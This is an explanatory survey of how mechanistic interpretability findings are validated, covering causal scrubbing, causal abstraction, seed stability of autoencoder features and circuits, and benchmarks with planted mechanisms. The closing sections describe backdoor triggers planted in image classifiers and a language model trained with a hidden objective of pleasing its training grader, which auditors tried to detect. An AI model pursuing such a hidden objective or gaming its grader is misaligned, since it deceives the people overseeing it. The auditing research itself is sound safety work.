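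The position-by-position hypothesis did worst at first because a single false alarm makes the third head mark a string as unbalanced. The test takes the head's input at each position from a different string. If each replacement had a 2% chance of causing a false alarm, a balanced string of 40 parentheses would trigger at least one 55% of the time. The team had assumed that an earlier head attends only to the current position and those to its right, but it also attends somewhat to positions on the left. Allowing for this raised the score from 77% to 84%.

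These percentages are less impressive when compared with a constant guess. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, and guessing a 26% probability of balance for every string gives a loss of 0.573. On the same scale this recovers 87% of the loss, more than the most detailed hypothesis and almost as much as the first. The most detailed hypothesis does better on accuracy, at 82% compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The scrubbed model remains very confident, so its mistakes add a lot to the loss, and the team expected a simple rescaling of its outputs to reduce the loss considerably. The percentage is more useful for comparing hypotheses about this model than for judging whether any of them is good.

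### Induction heads

In the second application, the team tested the usual explanation of how an induction circuit completes a repeated "Dursley". A head in the first layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. An induction head in the second layer then attends to the earlier token that followed "urs", which is "ley", and copies it to the output. To do this, the induction head matches the current token's query against the keys of earlier tokens and copies the values of those that match. Under this explanation, queries and values come directly from the word embeddings, and keys come only from the first-layer head.

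The model had two layers of eight attention heads each and no multi-layer perceptrons. The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports a loss of 0.160 on web text ending in tokens where repetition often helps predict the next token. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with those from another text raised the loss to 0.213. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 increase, so they aren't comparable with those for the parenthesis checker. The first three columns show tests of one input to the induction heads at a time, and the last shows a test of all three together.

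| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys draw on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead simplifies three of those heads, for queries only | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

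In every row, the combined score is within about two points of the product of the three separate scores. For the usual explanation, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. Each error seems to remove a fraction of the score left by the others, so an explanation can have a poor combined score even when each separate score looks good.

The team preferred the last hypothesis to the one that scored 91%, because leaving heads intact doesn't explain what they do. The three simplified heads mostly attend to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer, this has the same effect as attending to the current token, so the hypothesis treats them as doing that. Because the team used the score to guide its refinements, 86% probably overstates the quality of the final hypothesis somewhat. But the low score for the usual explanation is good evidence that it leaves out much of what these heads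 use, at least in this small model. The team asked some of the researchers who had proposed that explanation to guess its score, and their guesses were roughly right.

### False hypotheses that pass

If a hypothesis is true, the replacements it permits should be harmless, but harmless replacements don't prove that it is true. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tested the method on small programs whose workings they knew. For one program, which added four digits in a fixed order, they tested 24 hypotheses about the order. The correct hypothesis had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels, and hypotheses with more mistakes generally had higher losses. Causal scrubbing ranked the hypotheses sensibly in this case, where the program made no errors.

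Another of their programs adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2, so its error is always 2. To test the false hypothesis that the program ignores the last number, causal scrubbing replaces that number with the last number from another list. Half the time this changes nothing, a quarter of the time it reduces the error to 0, and a quarter of the time it raises the error to 4. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs, which here would change half the time.

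Even so, there are reasons to prefer the average. A defender of the method pointed out in reply to their post that an explanation may rightly leave out random noise in a model's predictions, and comparing individual outputs would penalize it for that. Another commenter objected that a component with no average effect on one dataset might matter on another. The choice depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the model's average performance or everything it does.

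Chan and colleagues list other ways a false hypothesis can pass. Suppose an induction head adds 10 to the score of the right token, a second head subtracts 3 and other components add 3. A hypothesis that includes only the first head still reproduces the total of 10, because the two omitted effects cancel out. Splitting a noise term into two halves and replacing each half independently halves the variance of the noise, which makes the model look better than it is. Redwood's team found a real case of this in the parenthesis checker, where adding detail about the third head's inputs raised the score, although more detail would normally lower it.

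A hypothesis can even supply information that the model lacks. Chan and colleagues imagine a model that has to guess an unpredictable bit. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0. The model guesses in easy rounds and declines in hard ones, which averages 0.25 points. Suppose someone claims that it gives the right answer in hard rounds. The test may then replace a hard round with any round that has the same answer under the hypothesis. Half of these are easy rounds where the model guessed that answer, so the scrubbed model is right in half of the hard rounds and its average rises to about 2.6. A careful reader would notice a score that much better than the model's own, but a smaller gain could offset an error elsewhere in the explanation.

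Researchers may also rewrite the model's graph before the test, as long as the outputs stay the same on every input. This lets them test claims about a single direction in an activation, for example. But it also lets them replace the model with a lookup table of its answers, which would pass the test without explaining how the model works. Chan and colleagues consider this freedom one of the method's biggest theoretical problems.

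Some hypotheses pass because they are true but vague. If one step in the hypothesis is "sorts the list", the test can't tell which sorting algorithm the model uses. To test for a particular algorithm, the researcher has to break that step into smaller ones. The test also can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data. If every past-tense verb in our researcher's sentences ended in "ed", the claims that N responds to past tense and that it responds to "ed" would permit the same replacements. And if a claim concerns a rare combination, such as one name at three particular positions, the data may contain no second text with that combination to swap in.

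Redwood's researchers suggest letting an opponent add claims to a hypothesis, each of which rules out some replacements. If the score changes a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. In the example of the three contributions, adding the head that subtracts 3 lowers the total from 10 to 7 and exposes the omission. This wouldn't catch the program that adds 2, because any rule that still allows a swap from +1 to −1 also allows the reverse, so the errors keep cancelling. Choosing the worst permitted swap for each input would catch it, by raising the average error from 2 to 3. The proposal was also incomplete, because the researchers had no way to combine two hypotheses that rewrite the model's graph in incompatible ways.

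### Causal abstraction

Geiger and his collaborators developed a related test, causal abstraction, in a series of papers that Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces back to 2020. Its basic step is an interchange intervention, which makes the same swap in the network and in the proposed algorithm and checks whether their outputs still agree. In the toy case, an interchange intervention could copy A's activation on (8, 0, 4) into the run on (2, 1, 9), where neither of the first two numbers is over 3. The algorithm's answer changes from "no" to "yes", so the network's should too. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because A has different values on the two inputs under the hypothesis.

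Causal abstraction can therefore test whether a part has its hypothesized effect, while scrubbing tests only whether the permitted swaps are harmless. An interchange intervention would also expose the false hypothesis about the program that adds 2, because changing the last number changes the program's output, although under the hypothesis it should not. The two approaches have become more similar since early versions of causal abstraction, which made one swap at a time. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

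A researcher still has to find where the network stores each of the algorithm's values, and a wrong guess can miss structure that is present. Distributed alignment search therefore learns the mapping, usually as a set of directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping can be any function. Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough mapping can act as a lookup table from activations to the algorithm's values. In their experiments, such mappings reached 100% accuracy on interchange interventions for the IOI task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

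Overpowered probes have the same problem, except that they use a classifier instead of an intervention. Restricting the mapping to directions prevents it from acting as a lookup table, but it also assumes that the model stores its concepts as directions, which may be false. Running the same search on a random network as a null model would at least show how much of a success comes from the mapping.

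*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets out axioms that an explanation should satisfy. The explanation's intermediate values should approximately match the network's, both for each step separately and for all the steps up to that point. Replacing the network's values with the explanation's should also leave the network's output nearly unchanged. Checking each step shows researchers where an explanation fails, which can't be seen from a single percentage. The team applied the axioms to a published analysis and to a transformer trained on 2-SAT, a logic problem. Both networks were small, and the axioms still depend on a suitable translation between activations and the explanation's values.

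### How far researchers use it

Few researchers have adopted causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, wrote in a later review of Redwood Research's post that it was moderately annoying to implement and made explanations look bad, which gave people little reason to use it. He also thought that the field wasn't very focused on checking whether its explanations were faithful. The results contributed to Redwood's decision to stop working on interpretability a few months later, which Shlegeris considered the right choice.

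Commenters on the post describe using causal scrubbing mostly on toy and very small models. One researcher wrote his own version to check a published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic, and the explanation held up well. Others used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. Variengien tested the IOI circuit on a larger model, GPT-2 small, and Shlegeris called the results mediocre. The method also inspired ACDC, which searches for circuits automatically by removing connections that have little effect on the output. ACDC needs only a dataset and a measure of the behaviour, so it can suggest a circuit but doesn't test an account of what the parts compute.

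Part of the difficulty is that nobody has established what a middling score means. One author said, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and called his earlier confidence a substantial mistake. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct, but he could not tell whether the lower scores meant "good enough" or "basically useless". He proposed using the score to search for explanations and then judging them by what they let researchers do, such as construct inputs on which the model fails.

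## Do other seeds, checkpoints, models and methods give the same finding?

The checks so far mostly test one explanation of one trained network, found with one run of one method. Repeating the work with a different seed, checkpoint, model or method may give a different explanation, and what that means depends on which of these changed. The table uses an autoencoder feature labelled "past tense" as the example.

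| What changes | What stays the same | What it may mean if the feature disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The autoencoder's random seed, data or size | The language model | The feature came partly from the tool |
| The language model's random seed | Its design and training text | The feature is peculiar to one model |
| The training checkpoint | The training run | The feature is temporary |
| The model's size or family | The task | Other models handle tense differently |
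| The method | The model and the task | At least one account is wrong or incomplete |

### Two dictionaries for the same model

A dictionary's features come out of training in no particular order, so researchers have to pair up the features of two dictionaries before comparing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.90 to B1 and 0.80 to B2, while A2 has 0.85 to B1 and 0.10 to B2. Both A features are closest to B1, but only one can be paired with it. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because this gives an average of 0.825, against 0.50 for the alternative.

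They ran the algorithm once on the encoder directions, which determine when each feature is active, and once on the decoder directions, which rebuild the activations. A feature counted as shared if both runs matched it to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" first compared two dictionaries of 32,768 features each, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their starting weights differed, but they shared just 42% of their features. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, two seeds of a 131,000-feature dictionary shared only 30%. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Older designs that penalize total activation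 were more stable than TopK, and earlier studies of small GPT-2 dictionaries had found that more than 90% of features recurred.

Label scores are a poor guide to which features will recur. Features that appeared in more dictionaries had better scores on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well. One of these, labelled "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", had a detection score of 0.865, although its similarity to the feature it was paired with in the other dictionary was only about 0.1.

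A feature that fails to recur may be part of a subspace that does recur, rather than noise. Suppose one dictionary uses the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. No direction in the first set has a similarity above 0.67 to any in the second, so the matching rule finds no shared features, although both sets span the same three-dimensional space. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found a similar pattern among the features that failed to recur. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report that those features carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that do recur. A claim about such a subspace could therefore hold across seeds even if claims about its individual features did not.

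Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with one trained on 500 million, using the same matching rule. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Design | Activations | Same partner in both pairings (%) | Shared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6 | 2.2 |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2 | 16.9 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5 | 28.9 |
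| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2 | 28.4 |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1 | 41.1 |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3 | 47.3 |

The smaller dictionaries reconstructed activations nearly as well as the largest one, particularly from 25 million upwards. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's individual features would remain after more training.

Agreement between independent runs would probably be lower than these figures. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair). That would almost never happen by chance in dictionaries with 16,000 or more features, so the runs probably started from the same random weights, which would help their features line up.

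### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 small. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A drop in error meant that a feature carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while a rise meant that the smaller dictionary already had something similar, so the same information was now counted twice.

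They found both kinds. In the dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match among the 768 features of the smallest dictionary. One of them responded to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and a researcher who used one could not notice the missing features from that dictionary alone.

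Many other features in the larger dictionaries were combinations of features from smaller ones, which the training objective encourages. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. A dictionary with a separate feature for each needs two activations of 1 to represent a blue square, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A single "blue square" feature that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs it equally well with one activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might learn six features, while a larger one has room for all nine combinations.

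To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of one large dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 simpler parts. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

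Whether GPT-2 has "an Einstein feature" therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task. That works for a task with its own measure of success, such as steering, but it doesn't help someone who wants a list of all the concepts a model represents.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

Circuit discovery usually starts by estimating how much each connection between components affects the answer, then averages these effects over many prompts and keeps the strongest connections. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the circuit changes when the prompts or settings change. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement.

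Their main test was a bootstrap. They drew 100 sets of prompts with replacement from the original prompts, so some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all, and searched for a circuit on each set. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54. The average index across models and tasks was 0.56, compared with about 0.8 when they generated new prompts of the same kind or paraphrased the old ones.

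Part of the instability came from variation across prompts that was present before any circuit search. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a typical connection had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its average size. The fast approximation that most discovery methods use increased this variation, and the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

The settings mattered too. The table shows the greater-than circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama model under seven settings. Error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's, and overlap is the Jaccard index with the third circuit, which Méloux and colleagues used as the reference.

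| Estimate of effects | How the search combines and replaces activations | Connections | Error | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | Sum, other prompts | 23 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Averaged over activations | Sum, other prompts | 17 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Averaged over inputs | Sum, averages | 28 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Averaged over inputs | Median, other prompts | 10 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Averaged over inputs | Sum, other prompts | 16 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
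| Averaged over inputs | Sum, averages by position | 33 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Two-point average | Sum, other prompts | 16 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

Six of the seven circuits have nearly the same error, but five of those six overlap with the reference by 9% to 57%. Differences in size explain some of this, because a circuit of 10 connections can overlap with one of 28 by at most 10/28, or 36%. Still, a researcher who ran only one setting could easily mistake its circuit for the only one that works.

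The results for the same model's other two tasks are less informative. Its IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, and the verb-agreement circuits did no better. Because these circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour, we can learn little from their instability about whether good circuits are stable. Méloux and colleagues suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Circuits should also have a low error, since a method that always returned the same wrong circuit would meet that standard.

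### Other seeds, checkpoints and sizes of the language model

Changing the language model itself is harder, because few developers release several training runs of the same model. Pythia is an exception, with nine extra seeds for some of its smaller models and up to 154 saved checkpoints per run. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues used the Pythia models to follow circuits across checkpoints and model sizes. According to *Position*, they found that the high-level mechanisms stayed consistent while the individual components involved changed considerably. The circuits also developed at similar points in training in models of different sizes.

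Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar split when they studied how models separate the meanings of words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between a model's activations for the two uses, and how well it predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. They then looked for attention heads that carry information from "marinated" to "lamb". In Pythia-14M, the smallest model, two heads in layer 3 stood out, and ablating them did more damage than ablating other heads in the same layer.

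When the search was repeated on nine other seeds of Pythia-14M, the ability to separate meanings improved sharply at similar points in every run, and attention to the informative word rose mainly between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended to that word most was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. The claim that layer 3 contains the heads that separate word meanings therefore holds for the original model but not for about half of the other seeds. The ability that was stable across seeds was also modest, since Pythia-14M's activations explained only 15% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 52% for Pythia-410M.

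The effect of ablating each of the two heads also varied across checkpoints. Ablating one did more harm early in training, and ablating the other did more harm later. Someone who studied only the finished model might conclude that the first head had never mattered much.

The finding also changed with model size. In Pythia-14M, inserting "kind of" between the two words made one head attend to "of" instead, which suggests that it mostly attends to the word just before. In Pythia-410M, several heads still attended to the informative word after this change, and some did so whether it was a noun or a verb. But ablating the six best candidate heads had only a very small effect, and no detectable effect in the final layers, perhaps because other heads performed the same function.

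### What should generalize?

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers need to specify in what respect two models have "the same" mechanism. He proposes five:

- function: some component does the same job;
- development: it appears at a similar point in training;
- position: it sits at a similar depth;
- relations: it works with the same kinds of components;
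- configuration: it occupies a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Only agreement across seeds is strictly necessary, but agreement across checkpoints, models and methods can strengthen the case. The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect "layer 3, head 2" to do the same job in two models.

Trott tested two of these on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. These heads emerged in every run after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The growth curves for this attention had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model and 0.95 between different sizes. The layer in which the heads formed was much less consistent, and in Pythia-14M it was again layer 3 or layer 4.

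The correlations are less impressive than they look, because 12 of his 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and any two curves that stay flat and then rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. The correlations do support his claim that the timing is similar. He also measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't establish that the heads do the same job.

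Trott expects a mechanism to generalize if it follows from the model's training task and the tokens it works with. For example, attending to the previous token helps any model that predicts the next one. Induction heads are his best candidate for a mechanism that generalizes, because they appear in models of many sizes, develop similarly during training and always work with a head that tracks the previous token. There is less reason to expect mechanisms defined by human concepts, such as separating word meanings, to recur across models.

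*Position* concludes that if individual neurons vary from run to run, a statement like "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level for a scientific theory. That seems right for claims about language models in general, but an auditor who needs to know how one deployed model works can use a fact about neuron 347 even if no other model shares it.

### Two accounts of one small network

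The sharpest disagreement between methods concerns networks that learn to combine permutations. A permutation rearranges objects, and five objects have 120 permutations. The network receives two permutations, *a* and *b*, and has to name the single permutation *ab* that has the same effect as applying *b* and then *a*. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses the same set-up and trains on a random 40% of the 14,400 pairs. The other 8,640 pairs combine the same permutations in new ways, so the network can generalize to them only by learning the rule.

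In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Every permutation can be written as a 5 × 5 grid of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row *j* and column *i* if the permutation sends place *i* to place *j*. Multiplying the grids for *a* and *b* gives the grid for *ab*. To score a candidate answer *c*, the network multiplies the grid for *ab* by the grid that undoes *c* and adds up the diagonal. The total is the number of places where *ab* and *c* agree, which is five only if *c* is the right answer. The network they studied used a slightly smaller version of these matrices, called the standard representation, along with one number for whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps.

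Their evidence was strong by the usual standards. These two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. The embeddings used 17 of the 120 available dimensions, exactly as many as the two representations need. Removing the part of the activations that encoded the standard matrix for *ab* raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, whereas removing the parts for *a* and *b* alone had no effect.

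Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They looked at each neuron's inputs before the ReLU and found that most took only a few distinct values. One type of neuron tests whether *ab* sends place 5 to place 1. If *b* sends place 5 to place *k*, then *a* must send *k* to place 1. The neuron assigns each possible *k* a number (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4) in its input from *a* and the opposite number in its input from *b*.

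Suppose *b* sends place 5 to place 2, which contributes −2. If *a* sends place 2 to place 1, it contributes +2, and the sum is zero. If *a* sends place 4 to place 1 instead, it contributes −2, and the sum is −4. The ReLU turns this into zero as well, so a second neuron with all the signs reversed is needed to detect this case. When either neuron is active, *ab* doesn't send place 5 to place 1. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of places, and together their results identify *ab*. The sets of permutations that give the same result are called cosets.

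Each team presented its account as how the network works. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan and colleagues use the case to argue for better auditing. Both papers had passed peer review and seemed credible, and only a third paper in 2025, by Wu and others, reconciled them. It found both accounts partly correct, but hard to compare because of differences in experimental method. (This is a different Wu from the one who replied to Makelov.)

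Both teams could have good evidence because the entries of the matrix for *ab* are the answers to Stander's 25 tests. For example, the entry in row 1 and column 5 is 1 exactly when *ab* sends place 5 to place 1. If the network ran these tests, a researcher could recover the matrix from its activations, and deleting that information would ruin the network's answers. The results that looked like confirmation of matrix multiplication were therefore just as likely under the rival account.

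The accounts do differ about individual neurons. A neuron that reads an arbitrary mixture of the entries in *a*'s matrix could take dozens of different values, while a neuron that tests for a coset takes only a few. Stander and colleagues compared how much a neuron's input varies within cosets with how much it varies overall, which can provide evidence for one account over another. Chughtai and colleagues' analysis was broader. It covered seven groups, two architectures and several seeds, and the same family of representations described all of them, although different seeds used different members of the family.

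### When several explanations fit

A better experiment could tell the accounts apart in the permutation case, but sometimes no experiment can. An explanation is non-identifiable if even unlimited data would not single it out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) made this argument with small networks, where many incompatible explanations can fit the same network and meet the usual criteria equally well.

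An invented network illustrates the problem. It computes whether exactly one of two bits, *a* and *b*, is 1, and answers "yes" if its output is above 0.5.

| *a*, *b* | h₁ = ReLU(a − b) | h₂ = ReLU(b − a) | h₃ = ReLU(a + b) | h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1) | Output = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

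The first two neurons answer every case correctly by themselves, and so do the last two. Each pair needs both its neurons, so one researcher could report h₁ and h₂ as a faithful and minimal circuit, and another could report h₃ and h₄. The completeness test from earlier would show that each had found only one of the network's two routes, because ablating either pair leaves the other working.

The test can't determine what the second pair computes. On one reading, h₃ counts the ones and h₄ detects when there are two, so the output is the count minus 2 if both bits are 1. On another, the difference h₃ − h₄ represents "at least one", and the circuit subtracts "both" from it. Patching activations along the directions from either reading gives exactly the output expected under that reading. The two readings are arguably descriptions of the same arithmetic, and either is enough to predict the circuit's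 answers, but a researcher who claims that the network counts needs evidence that favors the first.

More data can't remove this kind of ambiguity. Ghosh and colleagues proved that an autoencoder trained on part of the data will, with enough activations, converge to the same features as one trained on all of it, but their proof assumes that every best dictionary contains the same features, though possibly in a different order. If several different dictionaries are equally good, two runs may still learn different ones even with more activations. Non-identifiability should make results unstable, but Méloux and colleagues point out that small samples and rough approximations can also cause instability, and better methods could reduce those problems.

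### Agreement for the wrong reason

Agreement between runs is evidence only if a false finding would have been less likely to recur. Paulo and Belrose describe a case that did not meet this condition. Another team matched features between autoencoders for neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models and found good agreement. Paulo and Belrose then learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in that collection had started from the same random seed, so the agreement probably depended partly on the shared starting point.

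Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of real features recur in a second dictionary, compared with 10% of artifacts. Recurrence then multiplies the odds that a feature is real by 6. If a shared seed raises the artifacts' rate to 50%, recurrence multiplies those odds by only 1.2.

Runs with different seeds can still share a bias. The sparsity penalty favours a "blue square" feature in every run, so that feature could recur even if the model stores colour and shape separately. Ten runs of the BERT experiment on Wikipedia sentences would all show the same misleading pattern, and only testing on other text would expose it. The most useful repeat changes whatever the researcher suspects produced the finding.

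Disagreement needs the same care, so before training or downloading a second model, a researcher could write down which parts of her finding should recur. For the past-tense neuron, she might predict that other seeds will have some direction in the middle layers that responds to past-tense verbs, and that ablating it will lower tense accuracy more than ablating random directions does. She has no reason to predict that this direction will be neuron N. If a second seed stores tense in a different layer, she should drop any general claim about position, but the result doesn't weaken her claim about the first model.

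## Can a method find a structure that was planted in a model?

Two researchers can replicate each other's work and both be wrong, because neither knows what the network really computes. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known mechanism or behaviour in a model, giving the model to people or tools that don't know what was planted, and scoring what they find. For example, Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to language models, and another test used artificial activations with 3,200 known features.

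Researchers can measure how often a method misses a planted structure by testing it on models that contain the structure. To measure false positives, they also need similar models without it. Many studies plant something in every model, so they measure only the misses.

### Small transformers with known circuits

The most direct way to plant a mechanism in a model is to write it into the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into a working transformer. One of its example programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

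The compiler breaks the program into steps, works out which values each step can take, and turns each step into a perceptron layer or an attention head. In this model, a perceptron marks which tokens are "x" (1, 0, 0, 1), and an attention head in the next layer averages those marks over the current and earlier positions. The model uses 14 numbers per token, 12 for the input and one for each of the two variables. Researchers can test a circuit-finding method on the model by checking whether it picks out the right perceptron and head.

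Compiled models look very little like trained ones, because each variable has a direction to itself and most of the weights are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to implement known circuits. Their benchmark, *InterpBench*, contains 86 small models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

Gupta and colleagues enforced a circuit by making interchange interventions during training and penalizing the network whenever its output then differed from the program's. With this penalty alone, parts outside the circuit can still affect the output. Suppose node A should compute 3x + 2, the output is A + B + C, and B and C are not in the circuit. The network could set B to x and C to −x. On the input 1, A is 5 and the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Copying A from a run on 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the program predicts,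 so there is no penalty. But copying B alone from the run on 4 changes the output to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. To prevent this, they also swapped the parts outside the circuit and penalized any change in the output.

They trained their 16 main models until every swap on the validation inputs had the intended result. Replacing activations with averages confirmed that only the circuit's parts mattered, but replacing them with zeros showed that some other parts mattered too. The true circuit therefore depends on the type of ablation, as it did in the tiny network that Miller and colleagues tested.

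The team then ran five circuit-finding methods on the 16 models and scored how well each one separated the circuit's connections from the rest. ACDC beat subnetwork probing, a method that uses gradient descent to learn which components to switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not established which of the two was better. Attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, did poorly. A variant that averages gradients over several points did not differ significantly from ACDC, although 16 models may be too few to detect a modest gap.

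Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple models won't give faithful results on large ones. Their own findings weaken this argument. The gradient-based methods may have failed because these models had very small gradients, possibly as a result of being trained to perfection. If so, they might do better on an ordinary network.

Training a network on data labelled by a known rule does not plant a known mechanism, because the network can learn a different algorithm from the one that produced the labels. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes two puzzles in which Casper asked people to recover the rule he had used to label a small network's training data. Researchers solved both, but Casper accepted the second solution only with reservations, because they had explained how the network worked without finding the rule.

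### Triggers in image classifiers

With larger models, researchers usually plant a behaviour instead of a circuit. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They changed a small share of its training images so that it learned to associate each of 12 triggers with a wrong answer.

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the four triggers of this type work |
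|---|---|---|
| A small patch pasted into the picture | Smiley face → "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| A style applied to the whole picture | Jaguar → "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82% to 100% |
| An object that is naturally in the picture | Fork → "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

They first tested 16 saliency methods on images that contained a patch. A good saliency map should highlight the patch, but most of the methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector.

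They also tested nine methods that need no images with the trigger. These methods generate pictures, or search for natural ones, that push the classifier towards a given answer. For each method, 100 people looked at the pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. With the best method, people picked correctly 49% of the time. Nobody could reliably identify the style triggers with any method.

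*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that followed. One entry beat the 49% record. Contestants also had to find four secret triggers, all natural objects, by any method. Two of the five entries found all four, two found three, and one found only the spoon. Both entries that found all four compared the altered classifier with a clean one, a big advantage that someone looking for an unknown flaw in an ordinary model usually lacks. The style triggers remained unsolved.

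### Hidden behaviours in language models

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model with a hidden objective, to please the automated grader used in its training. Four teams who didn't know this then investigated the model, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Inspecting autoencoder features was one of the techniques that led to it. The study also used methods that don't need access to activations, such as having the model write the user's side of a conversation, so the teams' success doesn't show how much the features contributed. The study included no harmless models, so it couldn't measure how often auditors would report an objective that wasn't there.

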